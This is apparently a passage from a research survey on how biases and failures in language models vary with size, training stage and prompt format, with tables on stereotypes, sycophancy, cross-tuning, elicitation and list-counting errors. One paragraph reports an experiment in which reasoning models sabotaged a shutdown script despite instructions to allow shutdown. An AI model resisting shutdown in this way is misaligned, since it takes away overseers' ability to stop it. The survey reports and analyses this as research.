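Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, measured a bias that grows with size. They gave models the profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people would. The models' answers tended to be kinder or more socially acceptable than the real ones. With a question's $N$ options in order from least to most benevolent, the bias is

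$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{i}{N}\,(F_i - G_i)$$

where $F_i$ is the share of the model's answers that choose option $i$ and $G_i$ is the share of people's answers. The average over 18 models was 0.027. On a question with four options, that is equivalent to moving about one answer in nine up by one step.

In the Qwen3 family, the bias rose from near the human baseline at 0.6 billion parameters to clearly above it at 32 billion. Across models from different developers, however, those with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had slightly less bias, though capability accounted for only 16% of the variation. The two results are compatible because models from different developers differ in much more than size, including their post-training. Reasoning may also help the more capable models, since switching it on reduced the bias in all three models where Li and colleagues tried it.

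Names can bias a model too. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) had 16 models classify sentences whose wording already determines the right label. For example, if a sentence says a country's funding claims collapse under scrutiny, the right label is "not credible" whichever country it names. The models still favoured some names over others, and larger models had a higher average bias score than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076). However, the score rescales each sentence's results by their spread across names, so it depends more on how consistently a model favours a name than on how far the name moves its answer. Larger models may score higher only because they are more consistent.

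In *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that larger vision-language models showed less authority bias, meaning too much trust in the user. Total sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose with size in most models. The

 researchers asked questions about photographs in which every answer option was wrong. They counted a response as authority bias if the model chose an option without detecting a mistake in the question. If it chose an option but also pointed out a mistake, they counted this as a weak form of sycophancy. Better visual perception could explain both trends, because a model that starts to detect the mistakes but still has to pick an option moves from authority bias to sycophancy.

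### Judging groups together or separately

Whether a bias grows with model size can depend on the form of the question. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) ask models about the same material in two ways. Their toy example is a school that needs a maths teacher. In the isolated version, they ask in separate prompts whether the school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James. In the comparative version, they ask which of the two it should hire. Nothing in the prompts favours either candidate.

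They measured how strongly each of 12 models favoured one side and correlated this with parameter count. The table shows the results for gender. An asterisk marks correlations significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | What the model judges | Separately | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | stereotyped statements | 0.68* | 0.69* |
| RedditBias | stereotyped statements | 0.46 | 0.71* |
| BBQ | ambiguous stories | −0.24 | 0.20 |
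| DiscrimEvalGen | who should get an advantage | 0.02 | 0.82* |
| DecodingTrust | who made a toxic statement | −0.35 | 0.33 |

With race and religion included, 9 of 15 correlations were significant when models judged the groups together, and 1 of 15 when they judged them separately.

The difference arises partly because most models showed little preference at any size when they judged groups separately, so there was little for size to change. A model that says "yes" to every candidate shows no preference, even if it would favor one when forced to choose. Comparative questions can also hide a preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" scores zero for bias. If small models do this more often, they will look fairer than they are.

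The correlations also don't show which group the models favoured. On DiscrimEvalGen, the models favoured women, so the strongest correlation in the table means that larger models favoured women more. This is still a bias, but it does not simply reproduce a traditional disadvantage.

Reasoning reduced benevolence bias but made comparative bias worse. On RedditBias, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model had a preference of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1 when it reasoned step by step, and 0.00 when it had to answer immediately. These studies don't support a general claim about whether bias grows or shrinks with size, because the result depends on the bias, the form of the question and whether the models reason first.

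### When stereotypes appear in training

Saved copies of a model from different points in training show when a bias appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 of them, using pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

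In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the bias score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions also acquired their bias early.

Yahia and colleagues suggest that models pick up stereotypes along with other common word patterns. They tested this by counting how often the words in each pair occur together in the pretraining text, relative to chance. The more strongly the text favoured the stereotyped pairing, the more strongly the model tended to favour it. This correlation was absent before training and significant from step 2,000 onward. It fits the idea that scale-invariant failures come from simple cues that even a small model can learn. But they did not alter the text, so the result does not show that these word patterns cause the bias.

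In a second comparison, Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models with the same 1-billion-parameter design but different pretraining data. On StereoSet, a model trained only on the Dolma 1.7 collection scored 61.0% and one trained only on the DCLM-Baseline collection scored 61.9%. Models trained on three mixtures of the two scored between 61.4% and 63.5%, with no steady trend as the proportions changed.

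These differences are small enough to be chance. Across ten runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in random seed, scores on the same test had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. With that much variation, five models trained with the same recipe would have scores spread at least as widely as these five about 20% of the time. Scores for single categories vary even more. On CrowS-Pairs, another set of sentence pairs, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points between seeds.

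The training data could still be the source of the stereotypes despite the similar scores, because the recipes are mostly different selections of web text, which probably contain much the same stereotypes. The scores do suggest that switching from one large web collection to another is a poor way to remove a stereotype.

### Biases that post-training adds

Other biases seem to start later in training. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models with their instruction-tuned versions at five sizes. Instruction tuning increased benevolence bias at four of them, with the largest increase at 32 billion parameters, and slightly reduced it at 3 billion. So the same stage of training may have a larger effect on a larger model.

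Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied misleading cues, such as a user saying they believe the answer is C. They counted how often a model answered a question correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested when it was added. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did this about 5,950 times, and its base version did it 11 times. In three other model families, the base model's count was also under 4% of the tuned model's.

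These counts probably exaggerate the effect of post-training. A base model can only change a right answer to a wrong one if it first gets the question right, and the models had to answer with a single letter. Some questions came from HellaSwag, where the same Llama base model had scored at chance when it answered by letter without examples. Gupta and colleagues also found only weak traces of the cues in the base models' internal activity, which is better evidence that post-training creates much of this sensitivity.

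The exception was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, whose base version followed the cues about 5,580 times, more often than the tuned version. Its developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason but couldn't test it. If they are right, the bias came from pretraining data that carried the effects of another model's post-training, so it can't be attributed simply to either stage.

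Post-training often uses a reward model, which scores answers and is itself built from a pretrained model, so a bias that appears during post-training may have begun in the reward model's pretraining. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Llama initially lean towards words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma lean towards words about communion, or connection with others. Offsetting this difference took roughly 100,000 or more human preference judgements.

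Post-training can also weaken a bias. In the study by Elbouanani and colleagues, instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to names than base models, though both favoured the same names. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites earlier research in which some intuitive errors in early GPT models faded or vanished in ChatGPT, but instruction tuning gave other models biases that their base versions had lacked.

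### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows what changed, but not whether a different dataset would have had the same effect. Itzhak and colleagues tested this by exchanging datasets between two models, a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and Google's T5 with 11 billion, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models, and measured 32 cognitive biases in each.

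If the instruction data determine the biases, models that share a dataset should have similar biases, but if pretraining determines them, the similarity should be between models that share a base. The table shows four of the biases, averaged over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
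| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The framing effect and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) depend on the base model, while loss aversion depends on the finetuning dataset. Negativity bias also seems to depend on the dataset, but the averages hide large variation between seeds. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu 2 differed only in their seed, yet they scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10.

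To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. They then asked which way of dividing the points into two groups separates them better. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each model, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. The model's score is

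$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the silhouette score of the grouping is the average over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap.

Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, compared with 0.014 for random groups. Only grouping by base model did significantly better than shuffled labels. An algorithm that looked for the two most natural groups, without using information about the models' training, also scored 0.104. With separate scores for each scenario instead of one average per bias, grouping by base model scored 0.066 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.034, and both were significant.

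The base model mattered more than the choice of instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score, meaning that models with different bases were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. The profiles were also hard to reproduce. Itzhak and colleagues compared the average scores of their own OLMo and T5 models with those of the original developers' versions, which used the same base and instruction data. The correlations were 0.49 and 0.59.

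### From pretraining to pretraining data

Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models fine-tuned by other groups. Three were built on Llama 2 and three on Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters, and each was fine-tuned on either Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Grouping the models by base model scored 0.096, and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.014. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible split would occur by chance one time in ten. This replication therefore can't be significant on its own.

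The six outside models do help with one weakness of the main experiment. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues had used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones. This could have preserved more of the base model's behaviour than full fine-tuning would. The outside models had gone through full fine-tuning and still grouped by base model.

A larger problem is that the base models differ in more than their pretraining data. OLMo is a decoder-only model trained to predict the next token, while T5 is an encoder-decoder model trained to fill gaps in text. They also differ in tokenizer and size. The experiment groups all these differences under "pretraining", so its result could come from the architecture or training objective rather than the data. Architecture is a less likely explanation for the Llama 2 and Mistral results because their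 designs are much more similar, but these models still differ in more than data.

Cross-tuning also can't detect an effect that both instruction datasets share. If Tulu 2 and Flan each made a model more prone to framing, swapping them would change nothing and the bias would seem to come from the base model. This matters because the biases hardly showed before fine-tuning. T5's belief bias on valid arguments was −0.03 in the base model and 0.50 in the original fine-tuned version. Itzhak and colleagues believe that pretraining creates a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. Alternatively, the base models may have been unable to handle the questions, since both scored close to chance on MMLU (28.6% and 23.0%). Either way, the cross-tuning result is compatible with the evidence that post-training adds benevolence bias and sensitivity to cues, because the choice between two instruction datasets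 can matter little even if instruction tuning itself matters a lot.

The experiment also didn't vary size within a family, so it can't show whether any of the 32 biases would persist in a larger model. Answering both questions would take models with the same architecture, tokenizer and objective, trained on different corpora at several sizes. If the data cause a flat bias, changing the corpus should shift it by a similar amount at every size, whereas a bias caused by the architecture or the objective should stay much the same. A gap between corpora that widens with size would mean that larger models learn more of what the text contains. Giving every model the same post-training, and testing it before and after, would separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

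The corpora would have to differ in the relevant patterns, such as how often stereotyped word pairs occur, and not just in their source websites. Each combination of corpus and size would also need several seeds. The ten Pythia runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs, so with three runs per corpus the 95% interval for a difference would extend about 2 points either way. Two corpora, four sizes and three seeds would take 24 pretraining runs. Itzhak and colleagues ruled out even a single-size version as too expensive. Yahia and colleagues came closest to this design by testing 25 recipes, but at only one size.

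## Experiments that separate data, format and capability

Pretraining a grid of models is the most thorough way to find the cause of a flat failure, but it also takes the most compute. Changing a prompt takes minutes and can rule out some explanations, so it makes sense to start there and retrain models only if the cause is still unclear.

### Changing the prompt and the scoring

A failure that this removes has a format cause, while a negative result rules out only the formats that researchers tried.

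In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the ARC-Challenge science questions with 12 different prompts. When they scored the model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the listed options, accuracy ranged from 25%, about what guessing would achieve, to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. They then let the model write its answers and had another language model judge whether each one matched the correct answer in meaning. With this method, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

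A model's average accuracy can stay steady across prompts even when its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, under all 12 prompts. The model was right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt on only 52% of the questions.

A new prompt can also mislead by changing the task. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning models often sabotaged a shutdown script while working through a series of problems, even though they had been told to allow themselves to be shut down. Other researchers later found that the sabotage mostly stopped when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The original prompt had left unclear which mattered more, so the models may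 not have been failing at a clear task.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. Hakim's brief prompts affected both the length of the answers and how easily the program could grade them.

### Allowing written reasoning

A model that fails when it must answer immediately may succeed when it can write out its steps. The failure is then attributed to format, but requiring an immediate answer may have done more than hide a skill, since writing out the steps can help the model compute the answer.

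A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before producing a token. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so writing allows further operations. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that without written steps, transformers with fixed depth and very limited numerical precision can only solve problems in a class called AC⁰, which excludes even deciding whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s. It also proves that with $T$ written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results without written reasoning place transformers in a somewhat larger class, TC⁰. Written reasoning takes them into classes that theorists believe are much more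 powerful.

Varying the number of steps a problem needs can help show whether a model fails because the prompt is confusing or because it can't carry out enough operations when answering directly. If the model answers two-step versions correctly but fails ten-step versions with the same wording, the limit on operations is the more likely explanation. If written reasoning doesn't help at all, the model may lack the skill, or it may have written the wrong steps.

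### Fine-tuning briefly on the missing skill

If a few training examples remove a failure, the model probably had most of the skill already, but with enough examples, fine-tuning can teach a skill from scratch. The score before fine-tuning doesn't help distinguish these cases, because a model that lacks a skill may score the same as one that has it but doesn't show it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model takes from its training examples:

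$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two hypothetical models start by guessing on yes/no questions, for a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits. One improves all at once after 10 examples, and the other does so after 5,000. The sum of $\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}$ is then 9 bits for the first model, which had little to learn beyond what the task was, and 4,500 bits for the second.

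*Bits That Count*, the companion study with real models, finds that revealing a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, often only a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters are trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap, and so few parameters leave little room to store a new skill.

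Three things can make this test misleading. Models learn an answer format quickly, and the resulting early jump can look like a hidden skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The total also depends on training settings such as the learning rate. Finally, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes how a model can do well on its fine-tuning data by using an incidental cue, without gaining the general skill. The test should include some questions where that cue is missing or points to the wrong answer.

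Results can also differ by model size. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse, even though their validation loss fell. The smaller models may lack the skill or need more than 29 examples.

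### Changing the training data

Removing suspected examples from the training data and retraining a model of the same size tests whether those examples cause the failure. If the failure disappears, the model needed them to learn it. If it remains, they may have been the wrong examples, or the remaining data may cause the same failure. Removing the same number of random examples from another copy of the data and retraining shows whether the loss of data alone had any effect.

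Repeating only post-training is affordable, as in the Tülu 3 ablations, but pretraining costs far more. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, therefore combined ten experiments in one pretraining run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of them, with a different set of changes for each experiment. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave the same general results. Because the experiments could affect each other, Bordt and Pawelczyk also continued training existing models with different combinations of changes, and found negligible interactions. Their largest model had 2.7 billion parameters, so studying a failure at 405 billion is still expensive.

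In one of the ten experiments, synthetic maths problems replaced 0.09% of the training data. The model became much better at such problems, including some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. This shows that a shortage of suitable examples had held it back, but not that the original text had taught it to make mistakes. Testing that would mean removing examples rather than adding them.

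### Changing size, objective or architecture

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) have already built a grid of small models that varies data and size separately. For *DataDecide*, they trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. All 1,050 models are public, so other researchers can test them for a bias without training anything.

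If a failure's rate doesn't change with scale in any recipe but is higher in some recipes than in others, that would suggest the data is the cause, as in the design suggested for biases. If the rate is also the same across recipes, the cause may still be something they all contain.

The grid doesn't separate model size from the amount of training text, because each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Only the largest size has three complete runs per recipe, and even there the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some recipes. Magnusson and colleagues found that the better of two recipes at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion in only about 80% of comparisons, so an effect of data in a small model is useful but fallible evidence about a larger one.

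Changing the objective or architecture is usually the test that takes the most work, because a fair comparison requires tuning the training settings for both the old and new designs. If the failure disappears while the data stay the same, something about the old design was necessary for it. If the failure remains, the new design may have the same limit. Success on a small task may not carry over to others, as the masking experiments on the reversal curse showed.

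### An invented example

Suppose models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all fail 30% of the questions in a test. The table shows three invented outcomes of further experiments, as percentages of questions failed. Assume there are enough questions and training runs to make the large differences reliable.

| Outcome | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question helps | 28 | 12 | 4 |
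| Removing training examples helps | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither change helps | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If rewording the questions gives failure rates of 28, 12 and 4% from the smallest model to the largest, the original wording was hiding an improvement with size. That wording accounts for most of the failures in the largest model and hardly any in the smallest, which may lack the skill. The three models had similar failure rates on the original questions but were not failing for the same reason. Before accepting this explanation, researchers should try the new wording on control questions with the opposite answer, because it may contain a hint that larger models are better at using.

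If removing the examples leaves a 5% failure rate at every size, the failure has a data cause in all three models. Size affected neither how well they learned the bad pattern nor how well they did without it. The remaining 5% may have another cause. The result also doesn't show that changing the data is the only remedy, because this version of the experiment doesn't test a new wording.

If neither change helps, the experiments have excluded only one rewording and one set of examples, which is not enough to establish a capability limit. The next step is to check the answer key. If 30% of its answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will still be marked wrong 30% of the time. If the key is sound, fine-tuning can help show whether the models lack the skill. A drop in the failure rate to 5% after 20 examples would suggest that they already had it, while a drop that took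 50,000 examples would suggest that fine-tuning had taught it. A limit of the architecture would become the best explanation if no amount of fine-tuning or new data helped, but a different architecture trained on the same data succeeded.

### When causes overlap

Training data can teach a failure that only a certain question format triggers. Suppose that in the invented example, rewording also brings the failure rate down to 5% in the models that improved when their data changed:

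| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 30 | 5 |
| New wording | 5 | 5 |

Changing either the data or the prompt wording alone removes 25 points of the 30-point failure. Adding the two effects would therefore explain 50 points, more than the whole failure. Changing the data removes nothing once the new wording is in place, so the share of the failure due to data depends on the prompt.

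The model may have seen too few examples to learn the skill, and the prompt may be one that would hide the skill even if the model had it. In that case, neither adding examples nor changing the prompt seems to help on its own, and the 25-point gap closes only when both are done.

One way to get a single number is to average the effect of making the data change before the rewording and the effect of making it after. This gives 12.5 points in both cases, even though one remedy is enough in the first and both are necessary in the second, so the average is a poor guide to what a developer should do. "The share due to data" has one clear value only if changing the data removes the same number of points whatever the prompt and model size.

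Size can interact with training in the same way. A larger model may learn the right rule from data that misleads a smaller one, while better data would fix the smaller one too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) shows such an interaction in Qwen3. Accuracy rose more steeply with size in models using their trained reasoning mode than in the base or ordinary instruction-tuned versions, so the benefit of that training depended on model size. But the test format also changed, because the reasoning models wrote out their answers while the others were scored on the probabilities of the options.

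### Consistent and scattered errors

The failure rate leaves out whether a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hägele and colleagues measured this in January 2026 by asking each question at least 30 times and dividing the error into bias and variance. In the simplest version of their method, the correct answer $y$ is a list with a 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and the model's answer $f$ has the same form. If $\bar f$ is the average of the model's answers, then

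$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over repeated answers. The table applies this to two invented models that each fail 30% of the time on four-option questions.

| Pattern of answers | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
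|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time on 30% of questions, always right on the rest | 0.60 | 0 | 0% |
| On every question, right 70% of the time and each wrong option 10% of the time | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

If a small model showed the first pattern and a large model showed the second, the failure rate would be flat even though the failures had changed completely. Asking each question many times and taking the most common answer would fix nearly all of the large model's errors but none of the small model's.

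In real models, the effect of size on variance's share of the error depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, and sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Total error fell with size in every group. On the easy questions, variance became a smaller share of the error. On the hardest ones, its share stayed level or grew, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 behaved similarly, but Llama 3 didn't show the increase on the hardest MMLU questions. They also trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards a minimum. Bias fell sharply as these models got larger, and variance fell more slowly.

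Variance can make up a larger share of a larger model's error even if that model is no more erratic. Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer to a question nine times out of ten, and a larger one gives the right answer nine times out of ten. By the formula above, variance's share of the error rises from 10% to 90%, even though the larger model is more accurate and just as consistent. Graham and colleagues raise a related objection, and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on Hägele and colleagues' data.

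They also point out that answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. To reduce both problems, they wrote 175 short questions that were high-stakes or had clear answers. They asked each one 20 times and had a language model group the answers into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were highly consistent, averaging the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question.

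Fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model describe itself inconsistently. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 who it was, it took the same position all 20 times, but a version fine-tuned to write insecure code described itself in five incompatible ways. In two other models, fine-tuned on politically slanted economics, mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning set restored normal consistency, though the researchers ran only a few of these trials. Faulty training data can therefore produce scattered errors as well as consistent ones, so scatter alone is not evidence against a data cause.

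### Different mistakes on the same prompts

Wrong answers can also form patterns that don't show up in the failure rate. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (September 2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each list contained. The models had to reply with a single number. The table shows six of the models. The third column is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points.

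| Model | Wrong answers | Even minus odd | Most common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 42% | +36 | 12, 14, 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 29% | +40 | 12, 10, 14 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 21% | +10 | 12, 13, 10 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 62% | +24 | 10, 12, 11 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 62% | +5 | 11, 14, 9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43% | −24 | 11, 13, 12 |

Gemma and OLMo failed equally often, but Gemma did much worse on odd-length lists and OLMo didn't. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama also had nearly equal failure rates but opposite error patterns. A model's family often predicted the kind of error better than its size did. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen resembled the 14-billion one more than it resembled OLMo at the same size. One exception was the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which tended to give one fixed middle number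 for longer lists and so did better on odd lengths than on even ones.

Ait Hou and colleagues also ran several of the less demanding tests. Rewording the question did not remove the gap between even and odd lists in Qwen or Gemma. But when the models had to list the items before giving the number, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, Gemma 27B and OLMo all scored between 97% and 100%. The tokenizer seems unlikely to be the cause, because every model did better on lists of random strings, which have about four times as many tokens per item, than on lists of common words.

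The models also seemed to represent the correct count internally when they answered incorrectly. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to read the count from each model's internal activity. On questions the models got wrong, it recovered the correct number 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a formula trained on shuffled labels. The errors therefore probably don't come from a missing count, although being able to read the number doesn't prove that the model uses it.

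The source of the errors is less clear. Qwen's base models already showed the gap between even and odd lists, and instruction tuning widened it. OLMo's bias toward a middle number grew during post-training, but a search of its training data found no excess of that number. As with the maths mistakes that Wu and colleagues compared, the similarity of errors within a model family doesn't alone identify their cause.

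The same mistake can have different causes in different models. Reversing and halving the output of one late component corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in the two smaller Qwen models, but only about 5% of those in Gemma.
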